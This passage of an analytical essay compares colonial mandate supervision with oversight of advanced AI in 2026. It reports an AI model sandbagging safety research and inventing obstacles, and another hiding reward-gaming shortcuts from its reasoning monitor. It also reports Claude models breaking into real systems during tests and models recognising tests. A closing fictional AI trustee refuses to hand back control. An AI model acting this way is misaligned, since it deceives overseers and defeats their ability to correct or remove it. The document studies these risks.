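3. Each option gets a penalty equal to the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the fallback.
4. The method chooses the option with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty. The number λ sets how cautious it is.
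5. After the action, it adjusts λ according to whether the action did harm.

The last step produces the guarantee. The user picks a target rate of harm, α, and the method applies this rule:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Here harm is 0 for a harmless action and 1 for a fully harmful one, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel out one harmful action, a harm rate of 5%. If harm is more frequent than that, λ keeps rising until the fallback is always chosen.

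Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm over n actions is at most α + C ÷ n, where α is the target and C is a constant that depends on the setting. If C is 10 and the target is 5%, the limit is 15% after 100 actions and 6% after 1,000. The limit holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

The test used 300 real programming problems. In about half of them, the agent was secretly told to put a security flaw into its most thorough solution. Ten copies of a weaker model reviewed each solution, and each copy saw only four random files from the rest of the project. Without oversight, 55% of the chosen solutions contained a planted flaw, compared with 5.0% when the method's target was set to 5%.

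Oversight with the 5% target reduced the share of problems that the chosen solutions fixed from 29% to 14.3%. Always using the fallback, a quick solution with no planted flaw, would have fixed 12%.

The guarantee assumes that a harmless fallback exists in every situation, but for an AI that runs a power grid, doing nothing could be the most harmful choice. It also assumes that the overseers score every other option at least slightly differently from the fallback. The guarantee holds only on average, so it offers little protection against a rare catastrophe. Overman and Bayati acknowledge this limit and recommend separate monitoring for such events.

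The most demanding assumption is that somebody finds out afterwards whether each action did harm. The proof allows for delays and some random error in these findings, but not for harm that nobody ever recognises. This assumption was easy to meet in the programming test because Overman and Bayati had planted the flaws themselves. In the dam example, the supervisor would learn of the harm to the villages when the water reached them.

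The guarantee does not require the overseers to be good judges. If they can barely tell a harmful action from the fallback, λ rises and the agent uses the fallback more often. Good judgment makes the agent more useful, but its safety comes from the fallback and the reports of harm.

Zhang and colleagues prove a different kind of guarantee, for a person who reviews an AI's claim through a series of small checks. If each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, enough checks make it unlikely that the person will accept one. But each extra check is also another chance for the person to mistakenly reject a true claim. If the person does each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim that needs 30 checks has only about a 55% chance of passing them all.

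### Use by the leading laboratories

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that there was no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. They said this in passing while reviewing earlier research, and did not survey the companies. A laboratory could also be using such a method without disclosing it. Still, after eight years of work on debate and amplification, there would probably be some public record if either had become a standard part of training.

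Bodkin and colleagues think human oversight may fail first for a simpler reason. People may be unable to review all the work AI produces, even if they could understand any given piece of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Amodei and colleagues described the same shortage of attention in 2016, on a much smaller scale.

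### Judging a system and removing it

The methods in this field are ways to judge an AI system's output. Debate, amplification and weak-to-strong training use the judgments to shape the model before people rely on it. Calibrated conservatism uses them later to block particular actions, but it needs a selection step that the agent cannot bypass. None of these methods can remove a system that already holds power and does not give it up.

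Overman and Bayati modeled this dependence in *The Oversight Game* (2025), before they proposed calibrated conservatism. At each step, an AI agent decides whether to act alone or ask, and a human decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the agent has asked. If the agent acts alone, it does what it planned, even if the human chose to oversee it.

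## What outside reviewers of advanced AI could see and compel in 2026

In 2026 outsiders were trying to supervise AI companies while the companies were trying to supervise their own models. A company can hide something from an outside reviewer, but a model can also hide something from the company, and then the reviewer probably won't learn of it either.

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had unusually good access for an outside reviewer. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. All four companies took part in the assessment, but METR had no legal power over them.

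### A review of Anthropic's own risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argued that the company's models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and the report argued that Anthropic was very unlikely to have missed a severe and general case of it. Anthropic expected its safeguards to prevent a catastrophe from milder or known problems. It thought they were only "somewhat likely" to work if a model had a general misalignment that nobody had noticed, so for this worst case it was relying mostly on no such model existing.

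Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they depended on the company's account of itself, as the League's Commission had depended on the mandatory powers. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

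METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But it agreed mainly because it thought the models were not capable enough to cause one, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

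If models are safe mostly because they are not very capable, this agreement becomes less reassuring as they improve. The review's findings were already three months old when it appeared on 20 October.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR was already working on a much deeper assessment, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews with staff, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

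METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The main published evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates from its models' test scores. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. On these numbers alone, a sceptic could still argue that little had changed.

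The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic could redact anything non-public. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

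The redactions covered some of the points outsiders most needed to check. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up were redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress again.

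Outsiders can still reason from the headline figure, as Cotra does. More computing power and better algorithms both improve AI. If AI doubles the overall pace through better algorithms alone, the algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The estimate is very rough, and the redacted evidence might have narrowed it.

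### Did the reviews change anything?

METR was one of the few outsiders able to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

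The number two mattered because it was a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra's summary, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. METR may have had some influence, but Anthropic said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

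Anthropic's earlier reports show clearer signs of influence. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit sabotage. METR saw an unredacted version and then a revised one, which it expected Anthropic to publish in similar form. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February argument about automated research did not support its conclusion, and again expected a revised public version. So METR could get a company to argue more carefully, at least when the company was willing.

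Critics doubted that this amounted to a real check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September to embed evaluators in the company, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR was too small and had too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. METR itself had disclosed that it had these ties and shared a research centre with some of the companies' staff. Gyges thought an accountant with such ties would have to give up the audit.

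The terms improved after that. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported in Ukrainian on the news site InternetUA that six researchers had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over what the researchers published and could require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR could say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified.

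The November assessment did not fully follow these terms, since Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from it, possibly because METR had started the work two months before the announcement. Gyges was still right about authority. Anthropic had created METR's access and could end it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The November findings suggest that METR was willing to publish unwelcome conclusions, but they are weak evidence of this because Anthropic broadly agreed with them.

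### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded reviewers also depend on staff who will talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely staff could do so. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

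The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintained that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

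Both sides could be partly right. A researcher whose job is to inform an evaluator can still share something that the company's rules protect, and a company can enforce those rules more eagerly when the information is embarrassing. Outsiders cannot tell how far each side is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the researchers' colleagues now have a reason to say less when METR asks them questions.

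### Watching the models

Companies also have trouble seeing what their own models do. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic found the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of what its models had done.

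The original search missed a fourth break-in, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR in August found it in a set that the search had left out. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found nothing else as serious.

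METR's involvement was useful before it had reviewed anything, because somebody had to put the files together. But no team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts, so Anthropic used its own model to look for misconduct by its models, which works only if the model doing the checking does it properly.

OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when it was helping with safety research. To test this, OpenAI compared the model's performance on matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as research into making AI more capable. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing, and that it did not say it was doing worse work on the safety tasks.

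The six-percentage-point difference is more than a third of the model's score under the capabilities framing, but it would be very hard to notice in ordinary use. The model failed most items under either framing, so someone looking at a single failure could not tell whether the task was too hard or the model had held back. OpenAI's automated monitors also mostly missed the behaviour. The evidence came first from staff who became suspicious and then from a comparison across many tasks.

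The drop coincided with signs of ethical doubt in the model. Some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, might also trouble a person, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. A supervisor can respond to a refusal by explaining the task's purpose or giving it to someone else. But if the model quietly does poor work, the supervisor may conclude that a good safety idea has failed.

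The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap between the two framings. In Astra the gap grew during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so it could not be sure the next model would be free of the problem. The problem would also hamper methods such as debate if they relied on a model that was quietly holding back.

Three weeks earlier, Google had described a different way that developers can lose sight of a model's behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In one training run, Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally also penalised what it wrote in its reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

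*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that Google accidentally penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning during training. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have thought the training had succeeded. Google gives this as an example of why its policy is not to penalise models' reasoning. The policy is sensible, but a developer can break it by accident, as Google did here.

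Google also tested whether Gemini 4 Argon would sabotage safety monitoring when given a tempting opportunity, and it did not. In rare cases during training, the model tried to game its grading. Such tests are useful, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Anthropic listed this among the limits of its August report and acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

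### Requests and orders

In late November a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), replying for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

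The committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, wrote back the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's argument against publishing the material did not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz had already suggested that the US Congress subpoena the company, which would turn the request into a legal demand.

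White's letter also mentioned that Amodei now wanted legislation to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. A regulator could hardly enforce such a limit without the kind of evidence Anthropic was withholding from the committee.

Much of the restraint in 2026 was voluntary. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records that a Conservative MP, David Reed, asked the Foreign Secretary whether he had talked to the Americans about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next advanced model, and about a proposal to let the US government temporarily halt dangerous development. The minister who answered on 3 December mentioned neither, but said that Britain's AI Security Institute had strong relationships with the developers and continued to test the most capable models before their release.

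The US government had already shown in June that it could compel AI companies as well as ask for their cooperation. An executive order that month created a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

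In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* called the result a licensing system in practice. The public could not easily judge how the system worked. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government would not release details of the framework.

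The June order was stronger than anything METR or the Commons committee could impose. But a state with courts and police was ordering a company within its jurisdiction, and the company obeyed, so this was not a weaker party removing a stronger one. Anthropic still controlled the models and could withdraw them whether or not anyone fully understood them.

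## Mandate supervision and AI oversight compared

Writers seeking historical parallels to advanced AI have mostly chosen cases other than the mandates. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a popular proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares superintelligent AI to conquerors such as Cortés and Pizarro, and to the East India Company. In *The Opportunity in the Storm* (2025), Damodaran, a former UN official, comes closest to the mandates by proposing to revive the Trusteeship Council for AI. But the proposal treats AI as a shared resource that the Council would hold in trust for humanity, not as the guardian.

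The analogy between a mandatory power and an AI guardian therefore seems largely untried, and parts of it may fail. The idea of an AI guardian is not far-fetched, though. *All Watched Over* (2026) recalls that Dario Amodei has tentatively suggested a future economy in which AI systems decide how to divide resources among people, and comments that this seems to make the AI systems parents. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) compares such a future to a conservatorship, in which a judge transfers a person's right to make decisions to a guardian. It argues that people might hand over their decisions willingly, because the AI would make better ones.

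### Six features side by side

In late 2026 no AI system governed people in this way. The last column of the table describes the nearest existing arrangement, the supervision of AI companies and their models.

| | League mandates | UN trust territories | Advanced AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the report? | The mandatory power | The administering authority | The company, partly with its models' help |
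| Who may complain? | Inhabitants, through the mandatory power, and outsiders | Anyone, directly to the UN | Anyone, but with no dedicated procedure |
| Who may inspect? | Nobody, apart from missions on particular disputes | Visiting missions, on agreed dates | Outside evaluators, mostly by the company's permission |
| Who decides? | The League's Council, normally unanimously | The Trusteeship Council and the UN bodies above it | The company, unless a government steps in |
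| What follows a bad finding? | Criticism and publicity | Recommendations and publicity | Publicity, and sometimes a revised report |
| Who can remove the guardian? | Nobody, by any agreed procedure | Nobody without its consent | The company can withdraw a model, and a government can order it to |

Under mandates, trusteeships and AI oversight alike, the supervised party writes the main report. AI oversight adds a layer, because a company reports on models that it does not fully understand and that help produce the evidence. For example, Anthropic used Claude to search millions of transcripts for misconduct by Claude. By contrast, a British minister could read what officials in Tanganyika wrote to London without asking those officials to interpret it.

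AI oversight has no close equivalent of the petition. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares the IAEA with five existing ways of overseeing AI, from court rules on sentencing software to companies' voluntary safety commitments. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but Rost notes that the right's scope and enforceability are unclear. Rost also found that where companies regulate themselves, the people affected have no real way to contest what the companies release.

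AI is harder to inspect too. The IAEA's inspectors count centrifuges and test for traces of nuclear material, without having to be cleverer than the engineers they inspect. Rost argues that nothing comparable exists for AI, because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot show that it lacks one. Models can also recognise safety tests, with up to about 80% accuracy in research Rost cites, and may behave differently when they do.

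A visiting mission could also talk to people the administration had not chosen, whereas an evaluator who distrusts a model has few sources besides the model, its records and the staff who built it.

Even good inspection does not determine what happens afterward. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on 90 days' notice, and North Korea did so in 2003. Japan similarly left the League and kept the islands it held under mandate.

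AI supervisors were in a much better position to enforce removal than the League. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, although Rost had written that spring that no institution could compel a leading AI company to change, delay or withdraw one. Anthropic had no army with which to resist. An AI guardian that controlled its own power supply and defences would be in a position more like South Africa's.

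### The pessimistic argument

That possibility leads to an argument that supervision would fail against a much more capable AI:

1. A supervisor without force can remove a guardian only by raising its cost of staying or by changing what it wants.
2. In the mandates and trust territories, wards, rival powers and the guardian's own public raised most of that cost.
3. A far more capable AI guardian might face none of these pressures.
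4. So supervision alone would not remove it.

The claim about how a supervisor without force works is close to true by definition, but it omits that a well-meaning guardian might also step down because the supervisor told it something it did not know. An AI guardian would probably know more than its supervisor about almost everything, though people would remain a good source on what they want. A supervisor can also act before the guardian has any power, as the General Assembly did when it set a deadline for Italy's administration of Somaliland.

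The historical claim holds up well in the clearest cases. Syrian resistance and British troops got France out of Syria, and Cuban forces did much to get South Africa out of Namibia. The guardian's own public mattered less often, but elections in New Zealand in 1935 and Australia in 1972 changed policy in Samoa and New Guinea more than years of supervision had.

Nauru fits the claim least well, because its people had no army and no powerful ally. But Australia was giving up fairly little by then, so light pressure from the General Assembly was enough. The claim also understates how much supervisors added to the pressure from others. The UN, for example, refused to let South Africa annex Namibia.

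Whether an AI guardian would escape all these pressures is much more speculative. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses Cortés and Pizarro to argue that a small group with better planning and co-ordination can take over a far larger society. But it also says that Cortés needed allies among the Aztecs' discontented subjects, and that Pizarro exploited a civil war and populations already weakened by disease. An AI that needs people to mine its copper and repair its power lines is similarly dependent on them, and they can strike, as Namibia's contract workers did in 1971. Strikes would no longer put pressure on the guardian once machines can do that work.

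An AI has no voters, and no conscripts whose parents might turn against a war. The closest equivalent to a home public would be its users, who might well want it to stay. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives a small human example of how such support can reverse a removal. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and Altman was back within five days. He didn't need superhuman ability to return, because enough people thought they would lose more by removing him than by keeping him.

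Even if an AI guardian escaped every outside pressure, the conclusion would not quite follow. The argument mentions that a supervisor might change what the guardian wants, but it then covers only the burden of staying. The conclusion therefore also depends on the assumption that nobody could change the AI's aims. This assumption was roughly true for states, because supervisors seldom persuaded a government of anything important. It is much less obvious for AI, because people build it.

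### Choosing the guardian's aims

Developers might train an AI guardian to step down when its supervisors asked, whatever it would lose by doing so. Nobody could have trained Britain or South Africa to do this before giving them mandates. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown in this way. A corrigible AI guardian would be easier to remove than any mandatory power was.

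Overman and Bayati give some reason for optimism. They prove that, if designers set up the rewards in a particular way, an agent cannot benefit from acting on its own more often at the human's expense. They also tested a very weak supervisor in a simulation where an agent had to cross a grid and its usual route ran through lava. The supervisor, a simulated human, did not know the agent's goal and, when it intervened, picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask for help near the lava and reached its goal without touching it.

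A supervisor can therefore be useful even if it is much less capable than the system it supervises, provided the system chooses to ask. That depends on the designers getting the rewards right. It also helps that the hazard in this case, lava, is easy to recognise.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why mandate supervision may not carry over to an AI system that could overpower its supervisors. Such a system will accept removal only if it wants to or if its construction makes resistance impossible. Making it want to is the alignment problem again, and nobody has demonstrated a construction that would hold against a far more capable system. Rost leaves open the possibility that the AI would conclude on its own that keeping people's trust is worth the constraint.

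Training in 2026 was not reliable enough for developers to promise that a system had only the aims it was meant to learn. OpenAI, for example, could not find out exactly why GPT-6 Astra had started doing worse work on safety research without disclosing it.

Someone also has to choose the AI guardian's aims. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build human-level AI would have to decide what constitution its systems follow, and that its governing board would by default make the final decision, including on later changes. A handful of directors may then shape the guardian, which is closer to the Allies assigning mandates in 1919 than to a ward choosing its own guardian.

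Some philosophers would object even if the training worked. In the republican theory of freedom, which Philip Pettit revived, people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not that person ever does. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this theory to a benevolent AI. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that will not listen, but if they could not overthrow the AI, Sparrow argues, they would have only as much freedom as it chose to leave them.

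Sparrow thinks only an AI that could not act against people's interests would avoid this, and doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligent system. Fixing its motives permanently would also be risky, because its idea of people's interests might drift from their own.

This objection will not persuade someone who cares only about how well people live, but it matters in practice when people want to remove a trustee. If removal depends on the trustee's willingness to leave, nobody can be sure it will go until they tell it to. Fiduciary theory, which bases authority on a duty to act for others, accommodates an AI guardian more readily because it does not require people to have chosen the guardian themselves. But as Rost points out, it does require that the arrangement stay revocable.

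### Rivals and fixed terms

Several AI systems might check one another, as Britain checked France in Syria. Rost assumes a single system for simplicity, but accepts that several with different aims might make the arrangement more resilient and harder for any one system to dominate. The idea deserves serious consideration because a rival AI might apply the pressure that people could not.

Whether rivals check one another depends largely on what they want. The mandatory powers on the League's Council were rivals, but they joined forces to oppose hearings for petitioners. In the late nineteenth century, European states settled their differences over Africa largely by dividing the land among themselves. AI systems that have learned from similar data by similar methods might also share the same faults, so one could miss what another was doing even if they weren't colluding.

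A rescuer may also stay. In 1644 a Ming general let Manchu forces into China to help him defeat a rebel army that had taken Beijing, and after defeating it they ruled China themselves. Britain left Syria within a year of stopping the French bombardment, but Syria already had an elected government and a seat at the UN, and Britain had little money for another occupation. People who called in a second AI against the first would want to know beforehand what would make it leave.

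Another way to keep control is to grant authority in stages or for a fixed term. Rost's model is the Roman dictator, who took full command in an emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with the emergency in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than those around him, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused. Four centuries later Julius Caesar, who had a loyal army, became dictator for life, and his opponents killed him to remove him.

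Rost describes several ways a limited mandate might grow. Legislatures could keep adding to it because the AI had done well so far. In an emergency, the AI could exceed its powers, and people would be inclined to forgive it if the result was good. The mandate's limits could also be unclear, since a system that ran the ports would have views on trade and tax. Each extension might be a sensible, democratic choice.

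*On visions of a good future for humanity* raises a more worrying possibility, in which an AI at first lets people decide the things that matter less to it and later narrows that freedom. For the first few years, this would look much like a successful trial.

Stages are safer if moving from one to the next is not automatic. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device specify in advance which changes it may make, and any other change triggers a new review. For AI research, Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI help, as a doctoral student does in an oral exam. If those people did not understand the work well enough, development would stop until they did.

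The proposed audit would not require staff to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry in general understands. It could therefore identify staff who had stopped paying attention, but it could not establish whether a model was fit to govern. Even so, staged authority looks like the most practical of the replies, because it lets people learn about the guardian while they can still take its powers away. It stops helping once they allow a stage they cannot reverse to begin.

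### Wards that grow weaker

Colonial wards usually grew stronger over time relative to the powers that governed them. Tanganyika had very little national politics in the early 1950s but had a mass party by the end of the decade. The Second World War left Britain and France poorer. A supervisor that achieved almost nothing in one decade could therefore still see a stronger movement take up its arguments in the next.

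Delay may help an AI guardian, because people could fall further behind it every year even if they stayed as capable as they are today. They may also lose skills. *When Autonomy Breaks* cites a survey of 319 people who use AI at work, in which those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically. This is weak evidence, because people were reporting on their own thinking and less critical people may trust AI more to begin with.

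Bodkin and colleagues cite better evidence from Shen and Tamkin's randomised experiments on programmers learning a new software library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and on average they were not significantly faster. The last two skills are a large part of supervising AI-written software.

A human supervisor could also use a good AI assistant to check far more documents than the League's Commission ever did. But the supervisor would then rely on the assistant, and the experiments on human judges suggest that people trust such help too readily.

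*When Autonomy Breaks* uses the singer Britney Spears as an example of this kind of dependence. From 2008 to 2021 her father controlled her money and much of her life under a conservatorship, although she was well enough to tour and perform. She got out by going to a court, which had more power than her father. The wards of an AI guardian would have no similar recourse unless they had kept some power that the AI could not overrule.

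The League's Commission could also understand the reports it read, whereas staff at AI companies already struggle to keep up with what their models write. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee on the days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Cleaner code could explain some of the drop in comments, but reviewers who cannot keep up would also comment less.

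More reviewers would help with this. They would not help with a system whose reasoning no human could follow, however much time they had.

### Checks that fail together

Rost builds a broader argument on this difference. Theories of government, in Rost's view, have always assumed that those who govern and those who check them have roughly similar minds, because so far they always have. Rost imagines an AI authority with limited powers, human overrides and regular renewal, and assumes that it is at least trying to do its job. The paper then applies six standards to it:

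- legitimacy, which requires reasons that citizens can assess;
- accountability;
- corrigibility;
- freedom from domination;
- subsidiarity, or making decisions at the lowest level that can handle them;
- resilience when something goes wrong.

The imagined authority fails structurally on four of these. Rost thinks better institutions might fix the problems with subsidiarity and resilience, while those with legitimacy and domination would need new political theory. Accountability and corrigibility depend more on technical progress.

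An institution is accountable if outsiders can see what it does, make it justify itself and impose consequences. When one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint somebody else. The overseers of an AI far more capable than they are cannot follow its explanations, judge its answers or be confident that it could not evade a penalty. Rost expects all the checks to fail together in this case, because each depends on the overseers' ability to assess the system for themselves.

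Suppose three checks each miss a serious fault 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always fail for the same reason, all three miss it 20% of the time, and two of the checks add nothing.

The mandates suggest that checks can fail together even when everyone involved is human. The League's reports, its witnesses and most of its petitions came through the mandatory power, so one unhelpful government could weaken all of them at once. When South Africa stopped reporting in 1949, the UN could still hear petitioners and go to the International Court, because neither depended on South Africa's co-operation. Rost may therefore have found one case of a more general problem, which is that checks fail together when they rely on the same thing, whether that is the supervisor's understanding or the guardian's co-operation.

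Rost discusses an obvious objection, that the result is circular. The standards come largely from democratic and republican theory, which expects citizens to follow and contest what their rulers do, so an AI beyond human understanding was bound to fail them. Rost answers that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely meet the standard for accountability, while sentencing software does badly on legitimacy. This shows that the standards distinguish between institutions, but not that they are the right ones for an AI. Someone who judges governments purely by outcomes could reject several of them.

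Rost also distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people could not follow even with full access to it. If an advanced AI's reasoning is only hidden, better tools for looking inside models might make the checks work again.

Rost's comparison of existing oversight only slightly supports the theory. The table shows how many standards Rost rated as strained or failing for each arrangement, with the least capable AI at the top.

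| What Rost rated | Standards strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---:|
| Sentencing software in US courts | 3 |
| FDA rules for AI medical devices | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | 6 |

The numbers mostly rise with capability. But the voluntary commitments are also the weakest rules on the list, and the FDA, which has strong legal powers, does best. Rost assigned all the ratings alone and acknowledges that five cases cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of worse institutions.

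Rost's comparison does support the point that a supervisor with authority and control of the switch can shut a system down without understanding how it reasons. But the supervisor needs that understanding to judge whether a shutdown is justified, unless a rule, such as a fixed term, has settled the question in advance.

### The trustee of Tavia

Some years after Norland has left the invented island of Tavia, the island's parliament hands the electricity grid, the water supply, the port and the treasury to an AI trustee for ten years. A board of islanders receives an annual report, accepts petitions and may inspect anything at any time, which the UN could never do. The trustee performs very well. The power cuts stop and taxes fall. In year ten the board tells it to hand over control, but it refuses because it predicts that the islanders would mismanage the grid and that about forty people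 would die in the first winter.

The forecast in the trustee's final report may be right. The board can compare the forecasts in the nine earlier reports with what happened, and if those were accurate, this one is more believable. But a good record on power cuts does not show that the trustee is honest about whether it should stay, and the board cannot check the final forecast. The board can still read the refusal in the final report, and it does not need to understand the grid to see that the trustee has stayed past the end of its term.

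Petitions can show the board what the islanders want, and show the islanders how many others agree. If nine in ten sign, each of them knows that a strike would have support. But many islanders may prefer the lower taxes, and a petition to keep the trustee would be just as genuine. If the trustee runs the network that carries the signatures, it can also discard some of them or write a persuasive letter to everyone who is undecided.

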